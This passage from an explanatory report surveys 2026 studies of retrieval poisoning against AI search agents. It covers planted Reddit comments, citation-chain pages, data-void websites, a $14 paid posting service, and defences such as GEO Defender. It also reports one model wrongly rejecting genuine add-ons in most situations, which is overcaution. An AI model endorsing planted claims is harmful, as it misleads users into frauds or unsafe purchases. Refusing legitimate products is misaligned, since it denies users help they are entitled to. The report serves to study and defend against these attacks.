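The topic mattered at that stage too. STORM mentioned an invented roadside assistance firm every time it retrieved the altered page, but it never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. That seems plausible, since most cities have towing firms that outsiders have never heard of. But each topic had few questions, so these differences are uncertain.

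The percentages could be too high for current tools. GPT-4o-mini was already old, and a stronger model might notice that only one commenter had heard of Sol Azteca. The short-addition test also assumes that the search engine would include the planted sentence in its extract and that no moderator would delete it first. The percentages could also be too low, because the researchers put the text at the end of each thread, where some agents are least likely to read it.

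The researchers only counted which sites OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents cited for the same 176 questions. They didn't attack either company's product, although 404 Media presented the findings as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. User-generated sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4% (three citations) of those from OpenAI's. This suggests that a Reddit comment has a much better chance of influencing Google's agent, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's would resist an attack, because a tool can use a page without citing it.

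### Supplements and the people who moderate them

Zhang and colleagues later ran a test in which a false answer could hurt someone. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take a supplement or an experimental drug, all about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them. Most of the compounds lacked approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The planted text was a supposed user's account of finding the compound disappointing and switching to another one, which didn't exist.

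Co-STORM retrieved the text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the invented compound in 46 of those 99 reports (46.5%), or 10% of all 460. The rate was lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same pages.

These mentions weren't necessarily recommendations. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the report said that some people had switched to the invented compound for better energy and recovery. Someone already considering an unapproved drug could easily take that as a tip. The 10% figure shouldn't be applied to vitamin D or other well-studied supplements, because the researchers chose compounds that reliable sources barely cover, which puts this test somewhere between a well-covered subject and a data void.

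Real sellers were already trying something similar. Around the start of June, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They moved the discussion to weekly threads, TechSpot reported. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes their announcement, in which they complained that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer engine optimisation, another name for GEO.

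The moderators said they made the changes because of the companies' posts and a flood of interest in peptides and AI. Zhang and colleagues write that they learned of the changes after releasing a draft of their paper, which could give the impression that the study prompted the changes. 404 Media had also covered the ban a week before it covered the study.

One of the forum's moderators told 404 Media about a thread that shows why this is hard to police. The poster asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from a health app. After several people had replied, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking. The moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread.

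A 13-word comment gives a moderator much less to go on. Zhang pointed out that a forum can't stop people from recommending restaurants just because an AI tool might read their comments. Google's May spam rule doesn't help much either, since someone still has to recognise the comment as manipulation. Reddit replied that it has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and coordinated posting, and that it will ask accounts it suspects are automated to verify that a human runs them. This could reduce bot posts, but a person paid to recommend a product would pass that check.

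### Blocking, screening and comparing

Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the attack at three points and concluded that no defence they tested stopped it without making the reports worse. Their evidence is stronger for some defences than for others.

They first blocked eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's searches, which keeps out any text planted there. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it used about 10 pages per report instead of 12.5. An automated judge's average rating for the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

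The researchers argue that this rating mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand accounts. They're probably right, because someone trying to leave Comcast may learn more from other customers than from Comcast. But they didn't measure what users lose when Reddit is blocked. A better objection to blocking may be that it does nothing about a false page on an ordinary website, like Germain's.

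The second defence was to screen text before the agent used it. One common method measures perplexity, which is how hard a piece of text is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks used gibberish, which scores high. The planted comments scored slightly lower than genuine Reddit posts because an AI had written them in smooth, conventional English. A filter that removed high-scoring text would therefore be more likely to delete genuine posts than the planted advertisements.

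A language model could also screen each page for manipulation. The researchers estimated that screening only user-generated pages would require 7% to 11% more model calls, and screening all pages would require 33% to 61% more. They didn't report how many planted comments the screening would catch. If it worked, an extra 11% would be worth it for some uses, such as medical questions.

Finally, they checked whether a manipulated report looks different from a clean one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Co-STORM's manipulated reports scored 0.857 against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.723 against each other. The comparison is a bit unfair, since reports on different questions should differ more. Still, one false sentence doesn't change a long report enough for this kind of check to detect it.

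None of these defences included a search for a second source on Sol Azteca. A real restaurant normally has an address, a menu and reviews on several sites, so an agent could search for the name and drop the restaurant if it found only one Reddit comment. This seems like the most promising check for local businesses, although someone can plant the second source as well.

### Endorsing an invented product

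In June, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested planted pages that seemed to back one another up. It didn't count a mention alone as a successful attack. The answer had to recommend the invented product or service, or treat it as a legitimate choice.

They wrote 44 tasks, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave them to 13 models. Each model did every task once with ordinary search results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation. The planted pages replaced either the first result or the first three out of ten. The researchers made sure these pages appeared in the agent's first search, so P(retrieved) in the Cornell formula was 1. The results therefore show how models respond to planted pages they have found, not how often ordinary users would see the invented product.

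Two of the six conditions hid text in a page's code, one as an instruction to the model and the other as a factual claim. A third put the claim in the search extract but not on the page. These three hardly worked, with average success rates of 0.3%, 2.4% and 1.2%. The other three made the false claim look well supported, and they worked much better. One used a single page from a supposed authority, another used three agreeing pages that seemed independent, and the last used three pages, with the later ones citing the earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed an invented product in any condition. The table shows how often the other 12 models did.

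| Model | All six conditions | One supposed authority | Three agreeing pages | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
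| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

With ordinary search results, no model recommended an invented product in any of the 572 runs. The planted pages therefore caused the endorsements, even though at least seven of the ten search results were real.

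The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of conditions. The last two columns are more informative than the first, because someone who plants pages would presumably use whatever works. Results also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, the citation chain succeeded in 65.7% of consumer technology cases but only 18.2% of finance cases.

Chen and colleagues then looked at Gemini 3 Flash more closely. It endorsed the product in 39% of cases with one planted page from the agreeing set, 55% with two and 77% with three. Neither repeating a single authority's page up to three times nor moving the planted pages down the list of results made much difference. The model was responding to what looked like independent agreement. This fits Ray's worry about false stories that AI-written sites copy from one another, because the copies appear under different names and in different words.

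When the citation chain didn't get a model to endorse the false claim, the answer still moved noticeably towards it in 15% of cases. This happened in 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 264 attacked cases.

GPT-5.4 mini came second in the test, but it also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers. The researchers checked whether this possible conflict of interest had affected the results. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every judgment in a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and rewriting a sample of the planted pages with Claude changed at most one result.

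### Do stronger models resist better?

Each company's stronger model resisted better than its weaker one. Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku, GPT-5.4 mini beat nano, and the Pro versions of DeepSeek and Gemini beat their Flash versions. Chen and colleagues worry that people on cheaper plans get less protection without knowing it. Ray had made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's free version.

A model's general ability doesn't fully explain how well it resists planted pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed planted products more than three times as often as GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest GPT model in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed 18 cases that Gemini 3 Flash passed.

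The models that did well seemed to do so for different reasons. Claude Sonnet often detected signs of coordination in the planted results and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4 mini ran only 1.36 searches per task on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Relying on training is a decent defence for questions about password managers, because the well-known ones appear often in the training text.

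Chatbots should be much more likely to repeat a false claim about something new, and a smaller test supports this. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini for a suitable skill in ten situations, with three planted pages recommending an invented one. It recommended the invented skill all ten times and supplied the command to install it. Following such a recommendation could put a stranger's software on the user's computer. In a wider version of the test, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

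Claude Sonnet accepted none of them. But when there were no planted pages, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight of the ten situations and didn't give a useful answer in any. A tool that rejects everything unfamiliar will score perfectly on a test made of fakes, but it's little help to someone who wants to use a genuine new product.

In October 2026, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues reported in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* that stronger models looked up unfamiliar terms more often, and that planted warnings about those terms swayed the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

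Chen and colleagues found that instructing three of the weaker models to weigh their sources and look for independent confirmation helped somewhat. MiniMax's overall rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell only from 31.4% to 24.6%. Results also depended on the software around the model. With OpenClaw's standard settings, Gemini 3 Flash became twice as likely to accept a claim from a single supposed authority, while the other two models became less likely to.

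*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in September on a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones. The agents were worse at recognising false evidence when it came with ratings, certificates and other apparent support. Instructions to be cautious made them check more often, but once an agent had provisionally accepted an invented brand, it rarely rejected it after checking. An agent can check and find more planted pages, or find nothing and keep the brand anyway.

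### GEO Defender

A search company can also deal with suspicious pages before the model evaluates them. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe GEO Defender, a system that does this and then guides how the model uses the remaining pages. They built it to counter pages rewritten to attract citations from AI tools, for example by adding statistics or a more authoritative tone.

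The first part changes the reranker, which in these tests chose five of the ten retrieved pages for the model. Li and colleagues kept an existing reranker and trained a small correction on top of it, using pages in both their original and rewritten forms. They trained it to rank both the original page and another relevant page above the rewritten version.

The training works on changes in ranking rather than on the ranking itself. The reranker's scores for the ten pages can be turned into shares that add up to 100%. For each page, the system calculates

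r = log(share after the correction ÷ share before it)

If the correction cuts a page's share from 20% to 5%, r is log(0.25), or about −1.4. If the share stays the same, r is zero. Training pushes r for rewritten pages below r for honest ones, and penalises the system for treating two honest pages differently. A relevant honest page should therefore roughly keep its place.

Some rewritten pages still get through, so the second part gives the answering model written rules about sources. Li and colleagues had a model draft the rules by comparing successful answers with ones that had relied on a rewritten page or thrown out good pages, then revise them over several rounds. The answering model uses the rules to decide whether to treat each page as normal evidence, keep it as a fallback or exclude it. Because the rules are ordinary text, a search company can use them with a model it can't retrain.

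Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender on 616 cases with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without a defence, the answers cited the rewritten page 50.3% of the time on average. A simple warning about manipulative sources only reduced the rate to 47.0%, while GEO Defender reduced it to 6.2%. GEO Defender also worked on four rewriting methods it hadn't been trained on.

For GPT-5.5, the new reranker alone cut the rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, the rules alone cut it to 10.4%, and the two together cut it to 5.0%. But with the rules alone, GPT-5.5 cited only 78% as many honest pages as it did when nobody had rewritten anything, compared with 99% for the reranker alone. A company that wanted most of the benefit with little disruption could reasonably use just the reranker.

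Answer quality hardly changed on average, according to a GPT-5.5 judge that compared the defended answers with answers from unaltered pages. The judge rated the defended answer better in about a quarter of cases and worse in another quarter. GPT-5.5's own answers got slightly worse overall.

The fall from 50.3% to 6.2% is harder to interpret because an attack counted as successful whenever the answer cited the rewritten page, and much of the 50.3% may come from pages that would have been cited without any rewriting. The original reranker put the rewritten page in its top five in 345 of the 616 cases, or 56%, while a page picked at random from ten would make the top five half the time.

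This also means that GEO Defender probably pushes rewritten pages well below where an ordinary page would rank, rather than just cancelling an unfair advantage. That is fine if the publisher is a fraud, but many honest sites, which the first GEO experiments were meant to help, now follow the same advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than in method. A reranker uses only the text, so a clinic that adds accurate statistics to its website could disappear from AI answers along with the spammers.

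The rewritten pages in these tests kept the facts of the originals, so the results don't show whether GEO Defender would catch a false claim. Sol Azteca's comment and Germain's ranking were false, and neither was a polished rewrite of an honest page. Li and colleagues also planted only one page among ten, whereas Chen and colleagues got their best results with three pages that supported one another. Li and colleagues didn't test comments inside otherwise genuine threads, where demoting the page would also bury the real advice.

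The reranker would be least useful in a data void. It protects the model by choosing better pages, but if a search finds five pages or fewer, the planted page reaches the model however low it ranks.

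## Tests with invented subjects, October 2026

Germain tested two made-up rankings on one website and did not publish a count of the answers. Two research groups later ran the same kind of test on dozens of invented subjects, recorded every answer, and reported their results in October 2026. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, compared different kinds of subjects and sites. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, posted false claims on sites that AI search already cites.

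### Fifty-six subjects, one page each

Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. They kept 56 that seemed harmless and concerned subjects with almost no coverage on the web. ChatGPT wrote an article of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim. Each article contained several markers (invented names, phrases or numbers) that the researchers could recognise if an AI tool repeated them.

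The claims covered the five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd had described in ordinary search. For breaking news, Guerra and colleagues used events such as the 2026 Singapore Airshow. Their page about the airshow claimed that owners paint small aircraft red because the colour shows up best in humid haze.

To test newly coined terms, the researchers made up a "Mandate Skew Index", which supposedly measured the gap between a party's share of the vote and its power in government. Outdated terms leave a void because writers stop using a phrase before everyone stops searching for it. "Heart balm actions" were once lawsuits over emotional harm, but on the test page the researchers redefined them as claims to emotional security for pregnant women.

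A fragmented concept is a familiar thing under an unfamiliar name. Many pages explain plea bargaining, but a search for "Negotiated Guilt Resolution" may not find them. A problematic query assumes a suspicion is true, for example by asking why governments are using 5G towers to push people into rural areas. Reliable sources often haven't addressed the suspicion, so the page that best matches the query may be one that endorses it.

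The researchers put 20 articles on a domain that was more than six years old and had links from other sites. They put 21 on new sites at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and submitted those sites to Google by hand. They put the other 15 on new GitHub Pages sites and left those for search engines to find. Google indexed the articles on the older domain and on the submitted sites within 48 hours.

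Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each tool about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. Every question contained the invented term or claim.

Before publishing anything, they asked ChatGPT 23 of the neutral questions. It denied the claim in 17 cases and connected the claim to a real concept in the other six. A single new page was often enough to change its reply.

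The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%, though that share depends heavily on the mix of sites the researchers chose. The tool repeated the page's content with a link in 144 of those answers, repeated it without a link in 5, and only listed the link in 7.

| Site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
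| New, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, left alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros probably mean that the search engines never found those sites, so they don't show that AI tools reject new sites. New sites with no links got into 29% of answers once Google had found them. That result is better evidence than Germain's page that a site with no reputation can get a false claim into AI answers.

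An older domain helped a great deal with Gemini but not at all with ChatGPT. Each subject appeared on only one site, so some of the difference between sites could come from differences between the subjects. But the researchers tested all three tools on the same subjects, so this can't easily explain why Gemini and ChatGPT responded so differently to the two kinds of site. Gemini used Google Search, which may favour established domains more than whatever ChatGPT uses, which the researchers couldn't determine. The older domain also had links from other sites and automatic indexing, so its age may not have been what helped.

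### News worked best and conspiracies worst

To separate the influences on success, Guerra and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for the others. It expresses the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in a comparison group. Here, the comparison is the average across all five kinds of void, so a ratio above 1 means a page got into answers more often than average.

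| Kind of void | Subjects | Answers that included the page | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| New terms | 11 | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

The regression puts the average odds of success at 0.08, or about a 7% chance, partly because it gives the sites that never worked as much weight as the others. The odds ratio of 3.57 for breaking news multiplies those odds, not the chance itself, and raises the chance to about 22%. For problematic queries, the same calculation gives about 2%. The other three kinds of query didn't differ clearly from the average.

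Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines' preference for recent pages helped the breaking-news claims. That's plausible, but the events were mostly trade shows and conferences, which the researchers picked so as not to do harm. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi included the planted page. A silly claim about acrylic nails got into only one of nine answers about the Epstein case, the one heavily covered story in the test. The 49% figure may therefore be much too high for a war or a mass shooting, which reporters soon cover heavily.

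Loaded questions may have made the tools more cautious. The 5G claim never appeared in an answer, even though it was on the older domain. But a page describing AI regulation as a "global control grid" built by technology companies appeared in four of nine answers, so any such caution was unreliable.

Differences between individual subjects also mattered a lot, accounting for about 37% of the variation that the regression didn't otherwise explain. There were only 10 to 12 subjects of each kind, so choosing a few different ones could easily have reordered the middle of the table.

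The features that GEO firms recommend made no detectable difference. To choose which features to test, Guerra and colleagues first looked at how ChatGPT handled 282 difficult research questions. The odds that ChatGPT retrieved a page were 2.26 times as high for pages with accurate technical terms as for pages without them, and 2.11 times as high for pages with statistics. The odds were lower for pages with well-written prose. The researchers then included technical terms, statistics, citations, an early summary and safety advice in 46 of their 56 articles. The other ten had none of these features.

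The articles with these features did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. The study had only ten plain articles, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely. The two results are consistent if such features mainly help a page compete with others, since a page in a data void has few competitors.

### Asking sceptically

Asking sceptical questions did little to keep the planted pages out of answers. The pages appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, and differences this small could be chance.

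Asking sceptically had more effect on whether the tools warned users. Of the 149 answers that repeated a planted page's content, 40 (27%) included a warning or some expression of doubt. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Gemini warned users about half as often as the other two tools.

Together, the two effects make sceptical questions worth asking. Answers repeated the false content without any warning 25% of the time when the question was neutral, and still did so 15% of the time when it was sceptical.

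When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the effect was the opposite: the share of answers that included the page rose from 31% to 39%. Someone who repeats a sales pitch's phrases when checking it may be more likely to get the seller's own page back.

The same question could also get different results on different days. Over the last five days of testing, 23% to 34% of the subjects, depending on the tool, switched at least once between having their page cited, listed or left out. This makes it less surprising that people got conflicting answers about Germain's hot dogs.

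### Posting where AI search already looks

Guerra and colleagues had to get their own sites into search engines. Liu and colleagues instead identified the sites that AI search tools cite most, then posted on them as ordinary users.

In March 2026, they asked ten AI tools 120 questions about products, news, opinions and technical matters. ChatGPT, Google's AI, Grok and Perplexity draw mostly on the English-language web, while DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao draw mostly on the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 domains.

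Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu, had the most concentrated citations, with a fifth going to one publishing site that Baidu owns. DeepSeek's citations were the least concentrated, and ChatGPT's were also fairly spread out. Wikipedia, the site ChatGPT cited most, received only 3.2% of its citations, and its 20 most-cited domains together received between 30% and 39%, depending on the type of question. Google's AI and Grok cited Reddit most, and Perplexity cited YouTube most.

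On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of a tool's ten most-cited domains. A domain can host both professional and amateur work, so ordinary users may not have written the pages the tools cited. A newcomer's post also may not survive. Reddit requires only an email address to join, but its forums often require new members to build a good record before posting, and moderators delete many posts. Medium and LinkedIn also require only an email address, and posts there appeared within minutes with little risk of deletion.

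In April, the researchers invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". A non-existent institute had supposedly shown that it cut cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The researchers posted articles about it on nine sites, including YouTube and Medium, and asked each tool five questions a day.

Eight of the ten tools, all but DeepSeek and Qwen, cited the posts within a week. All four English-language tools did so, as Southern noted in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026). The table shows their answers from the first day each tool cited a post.

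| Tool | Answers | Cited a post | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 (94%) | 17 (53%) |
| Google's AI | 33 | 15 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 (37%) | 0 (0%) |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 (10%) |

These percentages leave out the days before a tool found the posts. ChatGPT took several days to find them, so over the whole week it cited them in only about a fifth of its answers. A citation also doesn't show that the answer presented the claim as true. Perplexity linked to the posts 13 times without repeating any details the researchers could trace. Its answers may have described the protocol in general terms or expressed doubt about it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct. On this evidence, all four tools will cite an invented concept, but only Grok regularly repeats its details.

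The posts did much worse on two other subjects, an invented keyboard and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. None of the four English-language tools cited the keyboard posts, and only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 4 of 35 answers. Many pages already discuss the future of programming, and shopping questions about keyboards bring up real products, so the results fit the idea that competition keeps planted posts out. The test can't prove this, because the subjects and the style of question also differed.

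### Ten more subjects

A single strange concept might have been a lucky choice, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a late-night soymilk stall, a theme park and a television show. They published one post about each subject on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN, then asked every tool three questions a day for a week.

The tools cited the posts in 680 of 2,100 answers (32.4%) and repeated a marker in 604 (28.8%). Material from the posts appeared in answers about nine of the ten subjects. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread. The tools cited posts about a photography project most often, in 58% of the answers about it.

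This shows that the Cactus Gravity Protocol was not an isolated case. But six of the ten tools and two of the three publishing sites were Chinese, so 32.4% is a poor estimate of the rate for someone using ChatGPT or Google. Perplexity was one of the three tools that cited the most subjects. Liu and colleagues don't give separate rates for the other English-language tools in this test.

They also deleted the 27 articles from the first experiment after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but several tools still cited the deleted articles. This suggests that a false claim can persist for a while after its source is removed.

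Publishing more articles brought more citations, but not in proportion. The researchers invented six more subjects and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu. The tools cited the single article 24 times and the set of 20 articles 128 times, about five times as often. ChatGPT cited none of the articles. It seems to make little use of Sohu, and a seller can't change that by posting there more often.

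### Thirteen posts for $14

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO firm to do the posting. They posed as researchers with a publication to promote and asked the firm to draw more attention to "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", an imaging technique they had made up. They chose the firm's cheapest option, $14 for posts aimed at one Chinese AI tool.

They paid at 6:16 p.m. By 6:44, the firm had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. At 7:44, Doubao, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details.

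This was one purchase, one subject and one successful tool, so it can't show how often such services work. The subject was also about as easy as possible, since nobody else had written about PedoSAT and the researchers asked about it by name. Paying $14 probably wouldn't make a restaurant Doubao's top choice in Beijing, but the price is clearly no obstacle for someone who wants to make an invented name look real.

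A filter that distrusts new accounts would have missed these posts because they came from older accounts. Liu and colleagues suggest instead checking groups of posts for accounts that suddenly change subject or near-identical articles that appear on several sites at once. They didn't test how well this would work, and honest companies also publish the same announcement in several places.

### Forty posts and one hot dog page

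One of the Fudan results seems to contradict Germain's. The researchers published 40 posts about a travel destination on their own WordPress site, and none of the ten tools cited any of them within a week. Germain published one article on his personal site, and less than a day later ChatGPT and Google were repeating it.

The WordPress posts were part of a test comparing sites that the tools often cited with sites they rarely or never cited. For each of five little-visited places, Liu and colleagues published one article on an often-cited site and a contradictory one on a site from the other group. The first citation or marker came from the often-cited site every time. The researchers then added posts to the other site to see how many it would take for the tools to pick them up. It took at least 20 posts, and the WordPress site did worst.

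The two teams' tests and Germain's differ in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| Site | Age | Indexing | Competing pages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germain's personal site | Existed before the test | Within a day | None known | Repeated within 24 hours |
| Guerra and colleagues' older domain | Over six years | Within 48 hours | Few or none | 56% of answers on day 25 |
| Their new sites, submitted to Google | New | Within 48 hours | Few or none | 29% of answers on day 25 |
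| Their new sites, left alone | New | No sign of it | Few or none | No answers on day 25 |
| Liu and colleagues' WordPress site | Not stated | Not stated | Pages about a real place, plus a rival test post | No citations in a week |

The clearest difference between the WordPress posts and Germain's page is competition. The posts were about a real place that other people had written about, and they also had to compete with the researchers' own article on a site that the tools preferred. Germain's page had no rivals, but Katie Notopoulos later had to compete with it for the same title and failed.

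Competition doesn't easily explain a complete absence of citations, though. Grok alone averaged 52 citations per question, so its answers about a little-visited place should have had room for at least one of the 40 posts if its search had found them. Guerra and colleagues got no citations at all only for the sites they hadn't submitted to Google. Poor indexing therefore seems the most likely reason for the WordPress result, since publishing more posts wouldn't help if search engines hadn't found the site.

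A site's age probably matters less by itself. Germain didn't tell Scientific American how old his site was. A site can have few visitors and still be indexed by search engines, which would help explain why his article spread so quickly. But new sites also worked for Guerra and colleagues when Google had indexed them, and the older domain worked no better with ChatGPT.

A week may also have been too short for the WordPress site. AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach Guerra and colleagues' older domain, even though Google had indexed its articles within two days. Germain's success within one day was fast by comparison, but not otherwise unusual. At least 17 of the 20 subjects on the older domain appeared in one or more of the nine answers for each subject. A page on a site that search engines already index, about a subject that nobody else covers, will usually get into an AI answer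 if people ask several tools.

Neither team ran the test needed to tell these explanations apart, which would involve publishing the same page about the same invented subject on old and new sites and recording when each search engine indexed it.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues name the services they tested in March and April 2026 but, unlike Guerra and colleagues, not the models. The services may have changed models since. Neither team tested Claude, so their results can't explain why it didn't repeat Germain's ranking.

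The companies may also have changed their tools in response. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten. The companies behind ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI were among those that replied, and indicated they would consider the recommendations in future work.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on later models. The closest evidence comes from tests by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented add-ons, though the researchers had placed the false pages directly in its search results. A newer model can evidently still accept false claims about unfamiliar names far too easily.

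In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images that were already circulating online. Several repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about it. Planting pages on subjects nobody else has written about tests a different weakness. Still, the results suggest Germain was fortunate that his hoax was corrected so thoroughly after he wrote about it, since a published correction doesn't always change what chatbots tell people.

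## Fraud and paid placement, July to November 2026

On August 24, 2026, authorities in Boise, Idaho, arrested Daejon Labrayae Love, 35, and Taylor Jamie Chan, 18. Both face federal charges of wire fraud and conspiracy, according to Eagle San Antonio's *Man posing as 49ers player accused of defrauding dozens of women*. The FBI alleges that Love met women through dating apps and told them he was an injured receiver for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, or sometimes a rich Swiss property developer. Chan allegedly posed as his financial adviser. The two are accused of persuading at least 26 women, some of whom took out loans, to put about $1.3 million into fake investments.

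ThinkAdvisor's *Fake NFL Player, Phony Advisor Charged With Swindling at Least 26 Women* (2026) adds that the FBI believes there are many more victims. All of these claims are allegations by investigators and prosecutors, and no court had tested them when these reports came out.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. Because of his false posts on social media, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player," according to the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

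That passage claims less than the article's headline. It attributes the false answers to Love's posts but doesn't claim that he wrote them to influence AI. He may have been writing only for women who looked at his profiles. The evidence that he knew about the answers is a since-deleted Instagram post, described by the LA Times, in which he shared screenshots of an AI Overview stating that "Daejon Love is a wide receiver for the San Francisco 49ers". He seems to have used a false answer once it existed, whether or not he had tried to produce it.

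The AI answer mattered when a woman tried to check Love's story. The answer was based on his own posts, though it looked like a second source. A search for his name was close to a data void, since few other people had reason to write about him. But the 49ers publish a list of their players, so an AI tool could have checked the claim, much as ChatGPT compared Ray's fake update with Google's official communications.

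We can't tell how much of the $1.3 million depended on AI. The quoted passage doesn't link any payment to an AI answer, and it doesn't separate AI from search engines. The word "occasionally" also suggests that many searches didn't support Love's story.

### A real company with a fictional website

A false page can mislead an AI tool even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. In June, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica was about to publish an investigation of America First Refining, a Texas start-up that wanted to build an oil refinery. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026), one of the reporters, recalls looking up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, another company that the start-up's chief executive, John Calce, had incorporated.

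After weeks of going through lawsuits, property records and corporate filings, the reporters thought Calce was struggling to fund a single project. But on its website, the storage company claimed to have more than 850 employees and room for 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world. Elliott briefly panicked that he had missed a multinational business.

The site named a chief executive with more than 20 years' experience and a chief technology officer, but Elliott found no trace of either online. Phone numbers listed for the company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrics and gynaecology office. He concluded that the company was real but its website was fictional, and that he had come across an "AI-fueled feedback loop" between the site and Google's unreliable answers.

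Elliott's account doesn't settle whether anyone meant to fool the AI. Someone could have written the site to impress investors, or filled it with placeholder text and never replaced it. Calce incorporated the company, but that doesn't show who wrote the site or why. The case is good evidence that a fictional website can make a company look established, but weak evidence of deliberate manipulation. The reporter who saw that something was wrong had weeks of research behind him, and a supplier checking the company in five minutes would have had much less to go on.

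### Fake customer service numbers

In April, the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 warned that AI tools were directing people to fake customer service lines, where criminals collect callers' details. In its survey, 13% of respondents said a search engine or AI tool had shown them a fake number, and another 22% weren't sure whether a number they had found was genuine. One in ten relied on phone numbers generated by AI, and 15% never double-checked a number.

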